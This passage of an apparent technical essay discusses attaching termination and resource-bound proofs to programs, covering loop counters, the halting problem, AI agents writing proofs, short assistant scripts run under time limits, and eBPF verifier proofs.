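The quantity 1000 − i starts at 1,000 and falls by one on each pass, and the loop stops when it reaches zero, so the loop runs exactly 1,000 times. If the author supplies this quantity, the host doesn't have to search for it or simulate every pass, and the proof would be just as short for a billion passes. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because the host can reject any program without a valid proof, or run it with a meter.

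Simplicity needs no such proofs because it has no open-ended loops. With proofs, a language could allow them.

The main obstacle has been the work of writing proofs, and AI agents can now do much of it, as they did for Miden's core library. Resource limits are also easier to specify than most properties, because the same limit can apply to every program, while the intended behavior of a contract has to be specified case by case. A host can write "at most a million steps and 10 megabytes of memory" once and require a proof that each program stays within it.

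A proof is still hardly worth writing for a script that an assistant uses once. Monty can run such a script in under a millisecond, and a time limit takes one line to set. Writing the proof would take the model far more computing time than the proof could save the host.

Proofs make more sense for eBPF, where a program may run millions of times after the kernel loads it and stopping it partway is dangerous. An agent could write proofs for safe programs that the verifier now rejects. The kernel would need to limit the length of the proofs, since someone could submit one that takes hours to check. Someone would also have to decide what the proofs must show. Sahu and Williams's two-minute program could come with a valid proof that it prints exactly 100 million greetings, but someone would still have to measure how long each greeting takes and decide how many to allow.
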